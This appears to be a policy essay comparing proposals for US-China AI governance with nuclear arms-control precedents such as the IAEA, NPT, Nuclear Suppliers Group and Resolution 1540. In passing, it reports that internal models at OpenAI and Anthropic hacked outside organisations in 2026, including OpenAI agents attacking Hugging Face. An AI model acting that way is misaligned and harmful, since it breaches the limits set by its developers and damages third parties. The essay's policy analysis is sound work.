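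All these reasons apply to the United States and China today. A bilateral AI treaty, with each country's inspectors in the other's data centers, would be closer than an international agency to what great powers have accepted before.

An agency could still help bring in other countries. The 1987 treaty covered missiles that only two countries had in large numbers, but a company that faced a limit on AI at home could rent chips in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. Other governments would therefore need to accept the same checks, and they would have little reason to admit American or Chinese officials. They would also want to know whether the two powers were keeping their own promises, which outsiders could not learn from the private meetings in Geneva. A permanent staff could develop testing skills that would not have to be rebuilt after an election. In a dispute like the one over Krasnoyarsk, the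 agency could at least publish a finding that came from neither rival.

Argentina and Brazil, which had competed in nuclear technology under military governments, founded a joint agency in 1991 to account for their nuclear material. It sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones, and the International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries. This compromise gives each country inspectors it trusts and gives other countries some independent assurance. But neither country had a bomb, and both had recently returned to civilian rule, so the agreement required less of them than a comparable one would require of the United States and China.

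### Whether a crisis would change minds

Many advocates expect the two governments to agree only after a bad scare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggested that a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could produce "deep and relatively quick international cooperation". It cited the responses to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

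The Cuban missile crisis partly supports this argument. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries were close to war. Within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and on a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Both leaders had seen how easily they could lose control of events and wanted to avoid a repeat.

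But the treaty was much narrower than the complete test ban the two countries had been negotiating since 1958. It left out underground tests because the Soviet Union would accept no more than three inspections a year on its territory and the United States wanted at least seven. The two countries could detect most other tests from a distance, so they banned those and went on testing underground. The crisis had made them more willing to ban tests they could already detect, but the Soviet Union did not admit inspectors for another 25 years, under a very different leader.

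Fear also encouraged the arms race. Soon after the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles in 1962 and more than 1,000 by 1970. A government that has just had to back down may decide to build up its power before it agrees to new rules.

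The September 11 attacks of 2001 produced quick cooperation. Seventeen days later, the Security Council ordered every country to cut off funding for terrorists. The obligation was broad, but it targeted a common enemy and put no limit on the weapons of the five permanent members.

The AI incidents of 2026 have had a smaller effect on the two governments. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that their internal models had hacked outside organisations, and they paused training and then largely resumed it. The incidents helped persuade Amodei that the industry had to slow down. The main new result between the governments was the agreement on an incident hotline. The incidents probably had little to do with even the AI dialogue, since Xiao dates the decision to hold it to Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

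Washington's public position barely changed. On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail the country needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (quoted in Forlini). Nine days later Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" development (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*).

This is only weak evidence about what a worse incident would do. Nobody died in July, and Amodei called the economic damage minimal. The Cuban crisis also frightened both leaders, because each had helped to cause it and could have died in it. In July an American company's agents attacked another American company, so Chinese leaders could regard the episode as proof that American laboratories were careless. A disaster that hit both countries might bring them together, but if an American system harmed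 only China, it might drive them further apart.

Waiting for a crisis is also risky because the first serious loss of control might be impossible to reverse. But if the world survives a scare, preparation will matter. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) urged governments to do the technical work on verification now, even though a political opening seems unlikely. The 1963 test ban benefited from such work. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva in 1958 to study how to detect nuclear explosions, so the negotiators already knew which tests they could ban without inspectors.

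Neither government has done the equivalent for AI. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, China has no body with clear authority to assess the risks of frontier AI, and the American evaluation process is voluntary and incomplete. If the two presidents wanted a verified limit today, they would first have to decide who in each government could negotiate it.

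## What the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in the nuclear non-proliferation regime

The United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles through bilateral treaties. To keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, they helped create an international agency with inspectors, and then a treaty that gave the inspectors much more to do. They negotiated that treaty during the Vietnam War, when Soviet-made missiles were shooting down American aircraft. OpenAI and Belfield both took the agency as a model for AI, so it matters how much the two countries let it inspect their own nuclear work.

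### An agency with few powers

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers donate uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for medicine, farming and electricity. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Soviet leaders were suspicious at first. In 1954 their foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that power reactors would spread bomb material around the world. Dulles did not understand that Molotov was right until an adviser explained it to him.

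Soviet diplomats joined the negotiations anyway, and in February 1956 twelve countries met in Washington to write the agency's statute. Shortly before they met, Eisenhower's disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, told colleagues that the American priority was to "prevent, retard, or minimize" nuclear weapons programs in other countries. The historian Elisabeth Roehrlich quotes him in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a set of reviews of research on nuclear history.

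The IAEA started work in 1957 with weak inspection powers. Its statute lists safeguards fifth among its functions, after tasks such as supplying material and training scientists. Inspectors could visit only projects that the agency had helped or that a country had asked it to check. For several years the Soviet Union sided with India and others who wanted to keep safeguards weak, and it began to support safeguards only in about 1963.

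The United States and the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by joining the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its statute did not restrict their weapons, and it reserved board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so both could be sure of one.

### The dispute over West Germany

In March 1962 a disarmament committee of 18 countries opened in Geneva, with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent joint chairs. Eight of its members, including India, Mexico and Sweden, belonged to neither NATO nor the Warsaw Pact. But the two chairs met privately and often settled a question before the others discussed it.

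The two governments found it harder to agree on West Germany. The United States wanted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it was also promoting a NATO fleet of 25 ships with 200 nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, including West Germany. American officials said the fleet would not spread nuclear weapons, because the United States would keep a veto over firing them. They also hoped it would discourage West Germany from wanting its own bomb. Soviet officials saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb, only twenty years after a war with Germany that had killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens. Both governments published draft treaties in 1965. The Soviet draft would have banned the fleet, while the American draft would have allowed it.

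Few European governments strongly wanted the fleet. In December 1964 President Lyndon Johnson stopped pressing them to join it, and over the next two years his administration let the plan die. By the end of 1966 American and Soviet negotiators had wording that both could accept. Countries with nuclear weapons would not transfer them, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". This ruled out a shared fleet but not the bombs the United States already kept in West Germany, because American soldiers controlled them. American officials explained this reading to the Soviet Union, which did not object.

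On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union gave the Geneva committee separate but identical drafts of the treaty. They had left the article on inspections blank. West Germany, Italy and four other countries already had their own inspectors through Euratom, the European nuclear community, and wanted to rely on them. Soviet officials thought this would amount to NATO allies inspecting each other. A compromise in January 1968 let countries negotiate safeguards with the IAEA "either individually or together with other States". Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA would verify their findings.

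The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. According to the list published by the IAEA, the United States and the Soviet Union voted in favour, while France, India and Brazil abstained. The treaty took effect in March 1970.

### What each side promised

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), divides countries into nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. A nuclear-weapon state is one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India tested a device in 1974, but the treaty would count it as a non-nuclear-weapon state if it joined.

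| Article | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Will not transfer nuclear weapons or help others make them | Will not make or acquire them |
| III | Will export nuclear material to the other group only under safeguards | The same export rule, and safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear work |
| IV | Keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and will share technology | The same |
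| VI | Will negotiate on disarmament | The same |
| VIII | Each can veto an amendment | Can block one only as part of a larger group, or as members of the IAEA's board |
| X | May leave with three months' notice | The same |

The treaty's third article gives the agency its main work. A country such as Japan must declare all the nuclear material in its peaceful program, and inspectors check that none of it goes missing. Inspection is the fourth rung on the ladder of constraint. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted no such duty, and the treaty requires safeguards only on what they sell to other countries.

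The veto over amendments also protects this arrangement. If every other country voted to extend inspections to American weapons plants, the United States could still block the change, and China has the same veto.

Article VI is the only article that requires the weapon states to act on their own arsenals. It commits every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline beyond "at an early date" and provides for no inspections or penalties. Officials in the weapon states have often read it as a duty to negotiate, which a government can meet without reaching an agreement. In a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, the International Court of Justice unanimously took the stricter view that countries must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

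The two superpowers had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads between them when they signed the treaty, and more than 60,000 by 1986. They later made deep cuts through bilateral agreements. The last of these, New START, expired in February 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the American and Russian arsenals.

The nuclear-weapon states now use Article VI against each other. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Has Been Central to the NPT Since the Beginning* reports that in early 2026 an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that all five "share the same obligation", a remark aimed at China. China replied in April that the countries with the largest arsenals must cut first. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026) called three-way talks with Washington and Moscow neither fair nor realistic at this stage. An AI agreement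 that committed the United States and China only to negotiate about their own programs could easily end in the same argument.

### The sites that weapon states open to inspectors

All five weapon states admit some inspectors, although the treaty does not require it. The practice began as a concession in the 1960s, when companies in West Germany and other industrial countries worried that inspectors would slow their work and might leak commercial secrets, while their American competitors would face neither problem. On 2 December 1967, President Johnson offered to open American nuclear sites too, except those involved in national security. Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the other three states followed in later decades. In its *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, the British nuclear regulator (ONR) still gives this fear of commercial disadvantage as the reason for such agreements.

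The government lists the sites it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The American agreement covers all nuclear facilities, "excluding only those" with "direct national security significance". The American government decides which facilities those are, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. It has no duty to show the IAEA that an excluded facility belongs in that category.

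| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Sites offered | More than 250 licensed facilities since 1980 | 30 |
| Sites under safeguards in 2024 | 1 storage facility | 1 power reactor and 1 enrichment plant |
| Visits beyond the usual declared sites | Allowed, except where national security is involved | Not provided for |

In 2024, the five nuclear-weapon states together had ten sites under safeguards, and inspectors worked at more than 1,300 sites worldwide. The figures for 2024 come from the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026*, and the number of Chinese sites on offer comes from China's foreign ministry.

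The IAEA has a limited budget and little reason to spend much of it on countries that are allowed to have nuclear weapons, so the low numbers do not show that Washington and Beijing turned inspectors away. Inspectors who accounted for all the uranium in an American power station would still know nothing about the weapons plants. The American regulator says that since 1980 inspectors have visited only about a dozen of the facilities it licenses, mostly power reactors and fuel factories.

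The exclusion is better evidence of what the sponsors would not accept, and so are the rules for the sites they do offer. Those rules let a weapon state withdraw material from safeguards, whereas Japan cannot withdraw its uranium to make a bomb. For 2024, the agency could conclude only that the material it had checked in the weapon states was still in peaceful use or that the government had withdrawn it under the agreement.

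The United States has gone somewhat further than China. In the 1990s the IAEA asked countries to accept an additional protocol, under which they give inspectors more information and allow them into more places, sometimes at short notice. China was the first weapon state to bring one into force, in 2002, but its version leaves out the extra visits, which the American version includes. The one American site under safeguards in 2024, at Savannah River in South Carolina, also stores plutonium from the weapons program. This is a real concession, although the program no longer wanted the material.

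Non-nuclear states still ask for equal treatment. In April 2025 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, called on all five weapon states to accept the same comprehensive safeguards as non-nuclear states, which none of the five has done.

### Why two enemies cooperated

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained the treaty as collusion in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argued that it depended on both a superpower cartel that forced everyone else to go without the bomb and a grand bargain in which non-nuclear states gave it up in return for peaceful technology and a promise of disarmament. Scholars had usually chosen one explanation or the other, but Coe and Vaynman argued that neither arrangement would have worked alone.

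On this account, most countries would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than build a bomb and see their neighbours do the same, so they will forgo the bomb if they expect others to. A few want the bomb whatever others do. The superpowers have to coerce these countries, which is practical only because there are so few of them.

Enforcing non-proliferation among allies also requires both superpowers to take part. Suppose the United States threatens to withdraw its protection from an ally that is building a bomb. If the Soviet Union then offers the ally reactors and protection, the ally can keep its program and change sides. Expecting this, the United States might not make the threat. If both governments agree not to help each other's allies in such cases, each can put pressure on its own allies with much less risk of losing them.

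In August 1977, Soviet officials told Washington that a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Americans confirmed the finding and pressed South Africa, which abandoned its preparations for a test. South Africa still went on to build six bombs, which it later dismantled. In 1985 the Soviet Union got its ally North Korea to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by promising it reactors. North Korea left in 2003, more than a decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, and tested a bomb in 2006.

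Coe and Vaynman dated the change of policy to the 1960s. Before then, each superpower had found it useful to help some friends get nuclear weapons. But France and China became much harder to control around the time they got the bomb, and the superpowers concluded that nuclear allies were more trouble than they were worth. Coe and Vaynman tested their theory on data about how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it. The data supported the theory, and they concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

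In his review for *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this explanation of the timing. He thinks the decisive change was that Soviet missiles could now destroy American cities, which made both governments want a stable Europe. For Moscow, this meant above all keeping the bomb from West Germany. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat at the UN who said, "The treaty is directed against the FRG [West Germany]." India's 1974 nuclear test drew no Soviet criticism, partly because India could help to balance China.

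If Nuti is right, the treaty needed both a shared danger and a specific country that both sponsors wanted to restrain. AI has no obvious equivalent, because no third country has a frontier program that worries Washington and Beijing as much as a West German bomb worried Moscow. His argument also suggests that the United States cooperated because it had become vulnerable. It still had more nuclear warheads than the Soviet Union when it signed, so equality was not necessary, but its lead no longer protected it. Trump does not seem to think the United States is similarly vulnerable on AI.

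Another explanation gives more weight to American policy. The historian Francis Gavin's *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) argues that since 1945 the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths to keep other countries, whether friends or enemies, from having their own nuclear forces. The treaty was only one of its tools, along with sanctions, export controls, threats, and offers to protect allies so that they would not need a bomb. Gavin thought the motive was self-interest, since every new nuclear power could threaten the United States and limit its freedom of action. On this account, a leading power sponsors an agency to stay stronger than others.

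American policy was sometimes less consistent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help to arm the resistance. Defence secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". Pakistan eventually built its bomb. Roehrlich also pointed out that when American officials wanted support for the treaty, they exaggerated how long they had opposed the spread of nuclear weapons.

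Non-nuclear states also deserve some of the credit. Ireland campaigned for a treaty from 1958 and won a unanimous General Assembly resolution in 1961. The superpowers' drafts of August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and Mexico proposed the disarmament article that became Article VI. Other governments insisted on a chance to reconsider their promise not to acquire the bomb, so the treaty at first ran for 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, which gave up the non-nuclear states' best means of pressing the weapon states to disarm.

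These countries won mostly promises, and they could not enforce the most important one. Their pressure changed the treaty but could not get inspectors into the superpowers' weapons plants. Their demands explain much of the treaty's wording, but collusion between the superpowers better explains why the two enforced it together.

### How China came to join

The People's Republic of China had no part in the Geneva talks and did not yet have a seat at the UN. It had tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than three years before the treaty's cut-off date. When the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968, the Chinese press called it a fraud by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly. According to American intelligence, China helped Pakistan with its bomb in the early 1980s.

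China changed its position gradually as it opened its economy. It wanted to buy reactors from countries that sought assurances about their use. It joined the IAEA in 1984 and signed an agreement in 1988 to open some civilian sites to inspection. In June 1991 France announced that it would join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have left China as the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside it. China was then trying to repair its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In August 1991 Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China would join, and it did so in March 1992.

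Joining the treaty restricted China much less than it restricted most countries. The 1967 cut-off made China a nuclear-weapon state, with the same rights as the superpowers it had denounced. It kept its more than 200 warheads and went on testing until 1996. The treaty set no ceiling on warheads, and by 2025 China had about 600. It did have to become more careful about its exports. After American officials found that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan magnets for enriching uranium, China promised in 1996 not to help nuclear facilities that had no safeguards.

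China called the nuclear non-proliferation regime a fraud and sponsored it 24 years later, which gives some hope to people who want China in an AI agency. But China accepted the regime after it had built its own arsenal, and on terms that protected it. Chinese officials who remember this may see good reason to build up their AI before they agree to rules, especially if those rules give privileges to whoever is already at the frontier.

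### What the precedent supports

The nuclear regime is strong evidence that rivals will sponsor an agency together. The United States and the Soviet Union funded the IAEA, gave it legal authority over other countries, and put pressure on those that refused inspections. They continued to do so through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the arms race of the early 1980s. Neither trusted the other much, but each expected to be worse off if more countries had the bomb.

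The non-proliferation regime is weak evidence that the United States and China would let an agency limit their own weapons programs. In almost 70 years the IAEA has never had the right to enter an American, Soviet or Chinese bomb factory. It came closest through a project that began in 1996, in which the United States and Russia worked with the agency on a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. They worked on the methods and a draft agreement until the project ended in 2002, and neither country ever used the system.

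A sponsor's support for the agency can also change when it decides to act alone. In June 2025 the United States and Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. The agency stopped inspections and withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran then passed a law suspending cooperation. The United States was trying to stop Iran from getting a bomb, but afterwards the agency knew less about Iran's uranium.

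Julia Macdonald, another of the reviewers, asked whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. She was writing about nuclear weapons, but the same uncertainty applies to AI. Even if China wanted to, the nuclear terms would be hard to copy. Weapon states could separate their power stations from their bomb factories and open only the power stations to inspectors. Frontier AI can't be separated this way, because civilians and an army can use the same model in the same data center. An exclusion for sites with "direct national security significance" could therefore cover nearly all frontier AI in both countries and leave inspectors only the least important data centers.

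## An agency aimed mainly at other countries and non-state actors

Soon after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would agree on a protocol to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models" (quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander). He was describing the danger that terrorists and criminals might get a powerful model that somebody else had trained, and he didn't suggest that either country would change what its own laboratories built. In September, according to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump that their two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, *Always under human control*, 2026).

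These remarks fit the view that the two powers would most readily sponsor a regime that mainly limits terrorists, criminals, smaller states and companies that reach the frontier late. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argued that China would never accept a slowdown that kept it permanently in second place. A regime aimed at third parties avoids this obstacle because the two sponsors can agree to restrict others without settling which of them will lead.

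### What the agency would do

The agency would first have to know where the most powerful chips are. Belfield proposed giving each one a unique number and recording every transfer from the factory to the data center, and finally its destruction. Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could supply enough reports to start this registry. Only about 1 in 400,000 chips is this powerful, so the registry could ignore ordinary computers and phones.

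Auditors would then check chips at random. Suppose a company in a third country has registered 20,000 chips and secretly passed on 400 of them (2 per cent). An auditor who asks to see 200 randomly chosen chips has about a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The audit would not show where the missing chips had gone, but smuggling would be much riskier for a buyer who expected an audit.

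Running a trained model takes much less compute than training it, so a thief who steals one needs far fewer chips than its developer did. The agency could therefore set security rules for the files that contain a model's parameters. RAND has defined five levels of protection, the highest meant to stop the most capable governments. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

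To prevent biological misuse, the agency could require developers to test whether a model helps people make dangerous pathogens and, if it does, to block requests for that help. It could also set screening rules for companies that make DNA to order, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known pathogens. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily, but a customer they turn away can try a supplier that doesn't.

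Finally, the agency could pass warnings to all its members, whereas the American-Chinese incident channel connects only two governments. GCSP suggested giving companies about 72 hours to report serious incidents, including stolen models, harmful autonomous cyberattacks and failures of biological safeguards. New York State has adopted a similar deadline.

A third-party regime could apply different levels of oversight to different countries. Inspectors might visit a data center in Malaysia, while the American government only reported the contents of one in Texas.

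### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and for which the United States had provided heavy water. India had promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it called the explosion peaceful. Neither India nor France, a major exporter of nuclear technology, had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty's rule on exports left a large gap.

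The next year seven suppliers began to meet privately in London: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They drew up a list of nuclear goods that they would sell only if the buyer accepted international safeguards on them, and they promised restraint in selling plants that could enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Fifteen countries had agreed to the rules by the time they published them in 1978, and these countries became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

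The group has no treaty, inspectors or penalties. It decides by consensus, and each member applies the rules through its own export licences. Members also tell one another when they refuse to sell certain goods, to keep the buyer from placing the same order with another supplier.

After 1978 the group did not meet for more than a decade. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's secret weapons program had bought much of its equipment from companies in member countries, often as ordinary industrial goods. In 1992 the group extended its rules to goods with both civilian and nuclear uses. It also made most nuclear sales conditional on safeguards over all of the buyer's nuclear work. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

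Members have generally followed the rules in ordinary trade, and the rules have probably made a bomb slower and more expensive to build. But the most powerful members have made exceptions for their friends, and none was penalized for it. Russia sent uranium fuel to India in 2001 although almost all the other members objected. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India, whose test had led to the group's creation. China went on building reactors in Pakistan, which also rejects the treaty, and said that an agreement from before 2004 covered them.

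The group was also poorly prepared for private smugglers. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment program, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His network did part of its production at a factory in Malaysia, a country outside the group.

### Resolution 1540

In October 2003, American and British officials had a ship diverted to an Italian port, where searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya from the Malaysian factory. Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors.

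Governments must not help such groups and must pass and enforce laws against them. They must also guard and track dangerous materials and control borders and exports. The Council acted under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind all members, so these duties apply even to countries that never signed the weapons treaties.

The five permanent members worked on the resolution for months before the ten elected members saw it. At China's request, the drafters removed the word "interdict", which might have seemed to permit countries to stop ships at sea. Pakistan, then an elected member, voted for the resolution but objected to the Council acting as a legislature for the world.

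More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have reported on their compliance at least once, though many missed the original six-month deadline by years. A committee of the Council's members compares the reports with the list of duties. The committee has found more gaps in controls on biological materials than in nuclear and chemical controls. It can visit a country only by invitation and can't punish one that does little. Its records are therefore better evidence that a country has passed a law than that its customs officers enforce it.

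The United States and China could write a UN Security Council resolution for AI similar to Resolution 1540, and as permanent members either could veto any wording it disliked. The resolution might require every country to punish attempts to use AI for mass killing, to protect powerful models from theft and to report large stocks of chips. It would apply to every country much sooner than a treaty would. Judging by Resolution 1540, many governments would need years of help before their laws had much effect.

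### Proposals for AI

Dario Amodei asked the Security Council to start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, as Stanciuc reported in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026). Xinhua reported that he presented such a ban as something all countries could support. He is probably right, because they have already promised most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits its members from making these weapons by any method, and Resolution 1540 requires all countries to prohibit non-state actors from making them.

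An agreement that only repeated the ban for AI would therefore add little. It could add more by requiring governments to make AI companies test their models and block dangerous requests, since neither text covers those duties. Trump might also be able to support such an agreement, because he pledged in 2025 to help enforce the convention using AI (quoted by the Carnegie Endowment).

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is much more ambitious. It would deny advanced chips to countries without certified AI rules. Only a few countries would need to take part for the ban to work, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield argued that importers could not get around the ban by stockpiling chips, because the chips would be too old to compete within a few years. A country that lost its certificate could regain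 access by complying again.

Supporters of a regime sponsored by both powers can use only part of this plan. Belfield thought the agency would more likely consist of American allies and exclude China, because of the general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at American controls on chip sales, and fears of Chinese spying. China would then be one of the agency's main targets. A better Cold War comparison for that version is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

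Leaving China out would weaken the agency's threat to deny American chips to countries with no safety rules, because a Chinese company might offer them its own. Even slower chips would make the threat less effective. The nuclear regime had the same weakness whenever one superpower could offer reactors to a country that the other was punishing, and the two superpowers fixed it by cooperating.

Researchers who have written agendas for the American-Chinese dialogue disagree about how far it should go. Paul Triolo wanted the two governments to define red lines on model theft, use by non-state actors, cyber operations and biosecurity, among other subjects. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would constrain Chinese development somewhat and impose "modest constraints" on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both men expected too much,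 and did not want the dialogue to be a negotiation.

GCSP's article proposes focusing international rules on models that have abilities well beyond earlier systems and were trained with at least roughly 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 5 to 50 times as many as GPT-4. South Korean law and a Chinese technical framework already use thresholds near the lower figure. The article presents these rules as a narrow measure against a few extreme dangers. But American and Chinese companies train most models of that size, so the rules would apply mainly to the sponsors' own companies.

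### Whether the sponsors would escape

Each of the agency's tasks would cost its sponsors something.

| Task | Cost to the United States | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Its cloud companies would disclose more about what they own and rent out | Smuggled chips would be easier to find |
| Preventing theft | Slower work in laboratories, and harder spying on Chinese ones | Slower work in laboratories, and harder spying on American ones |
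| Biological screening | Compulsory tests, which its leading companies mostly run already | Possible limits on releasing models for download |
| Sharing warnings | Embarrassment when its companies have accidents | Embarrassment when its companies have accidents |

The sponsors could still train models as large as they liked, so they would escape the most important limit. Even so, China would find it hard to accept strict rules on open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse a dangerous request and ban the person who made it, but the developer of an open-weight model can do neither once people have downloaded it. Users can also retrain the model to answer questions it used to refuse, and nobody can recall the copies.

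An agency that wanted to keep dangerous models from terrorists would have to consider limits on releasing them. It might require a test before release and forbid companies to publish any model that failed. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Chinese companies rely on free downloads to spread their technology at home and abroad. MacCarthy and Schonander warned that China would see American pressure for such limits as a hidden attempt to hold back its industry. They also pointed out that the Trump administration would be asking China to restrict open-weight models while encouraging American ones.

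Open-weight models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. The staff used a Chinese open-weight model instead, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. A ban on open-weight releases might have left them with nothing suitable, although the incident doesn't show that every model is safe to publish. A company could share a strong defensive model with vetted users, but somebody would have to decide who qualified.

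Excluding open-weight models would be the easiest way to get China to sign, but a terrorist could then download a model that no agency had tested. Technical research might ease this tradeoff. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, suggested joint work on digital fingerprints that would help investigators trace which model a criminal had used.

Both powers would object to strict rules on cyber tools. Werbach thought neither was likely to give up using AI to recruit spies or to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Resolution 1540 shows how an agreement could protect such activities. It defines a non-state actor as somebody "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which exempts government laboratories and their contractors.

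The line is harder to draw in cyberspace, where governments sometimes use private hackers so that they can deny responsibility. To tell whether a hacker was a criminal or a government contractor, the agency's investigators would have to ask questions that neither Washington nor Beijing would want to answer. Governments also have a reason to keep quiet about the software flaws they find, because they may want to use them. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep secret, and since 2021 China has required technology companies to report newly found flaws in their products to the government within two days. The agency could expect warnings only about flaws that neither country wanted to use.

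American AI companies are non-state actors in the ordinary sense. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to a private laboratory, and nobody had stolen them. A rule requiring governments to prevent all private parties from causing such damage would oblige the United States to regulate OpenAI. That would constrain a sponsor's program, though the American government would choose the regulations and judge whether they worked.

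### Why other countries would accept unequal rules

Governments should find rules against non-state actors fairly easy to accept, since few would defend terrorists' access to pathogens. Restrictions on smaller states and late-coming companies would probably be harder to accept. Pakistan's foreign minister told the Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg took this as a criticism of American chip controls, or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. She also noted that a few rich companies could most easily afford the testing and verification that OpenAI and Anthropic sought.

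Belfield expected the same complaint. He wrote that critics might think his agreement unfairly divides countries allowed to have a dangerous capability from those that are not, and that the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large chip importers, might resent it. He answered that they would join to keep their access to chips. That might persuade them to sign, but countries that join for this reason would leave or cheat once they found another supplier.

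The nuclear treaty offered countries peaceful technology in return for giving up the bomb. An AI agency could offer chips, access to leading models and help with testing. But countries that gave up the bomb could still have nuclear power stations and a modern economy, while those that gave up frontier AI might worry about falling behind in medicine, industry and defence all at once, so they would want a better offer. The agency could reduce resentment by applying the same security and testing rules to every company above a threshold, wherever it was based, but the sponsors would then lose some of their privileges.

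China would also have to protect its reputation. It founded WAICO to share AI with the developing world. If it then helped the United States decide who could have advanced chips, members such as Pakistan could accuse it of joining the kind of superpower monopoly that the Chinese press denounced in 1968. China would therefore probably prefer rules that target terrorists rather than countries.

Many middle powers want rules aimed at frontier developers. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a single set of global standards for safe AI (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). An agency that mostly exempted American and Chinese laboratories would leave out the companies that worry these governments most.

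### A first step or a substitute

People who want limits on the two powers disagree about whether to support such an agency. GCSP's article argues for starting with one, on the grounds that countries first respond to a new technology with practical measures against particular risks, and almost never with comprehensive rules. It cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance. Amodei's plan for the Council similarly began with a narrow ban and then moved to systems for verifying what other countries' models could do.

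Aviation is the best of these examples. In 1944 governments agreed on a convention that led to common safety standards, and the UN's aviation agency now audits how countries apply them. It has audited both the United States and China. Great powers accept the audits because their airlines need permission to land abroad, and other countries want to know that the aircraft are safe. AI companies that sell abroad might accept common tests for the same reason. But the convention does not cover military aircraft or stop any country from building better ones.

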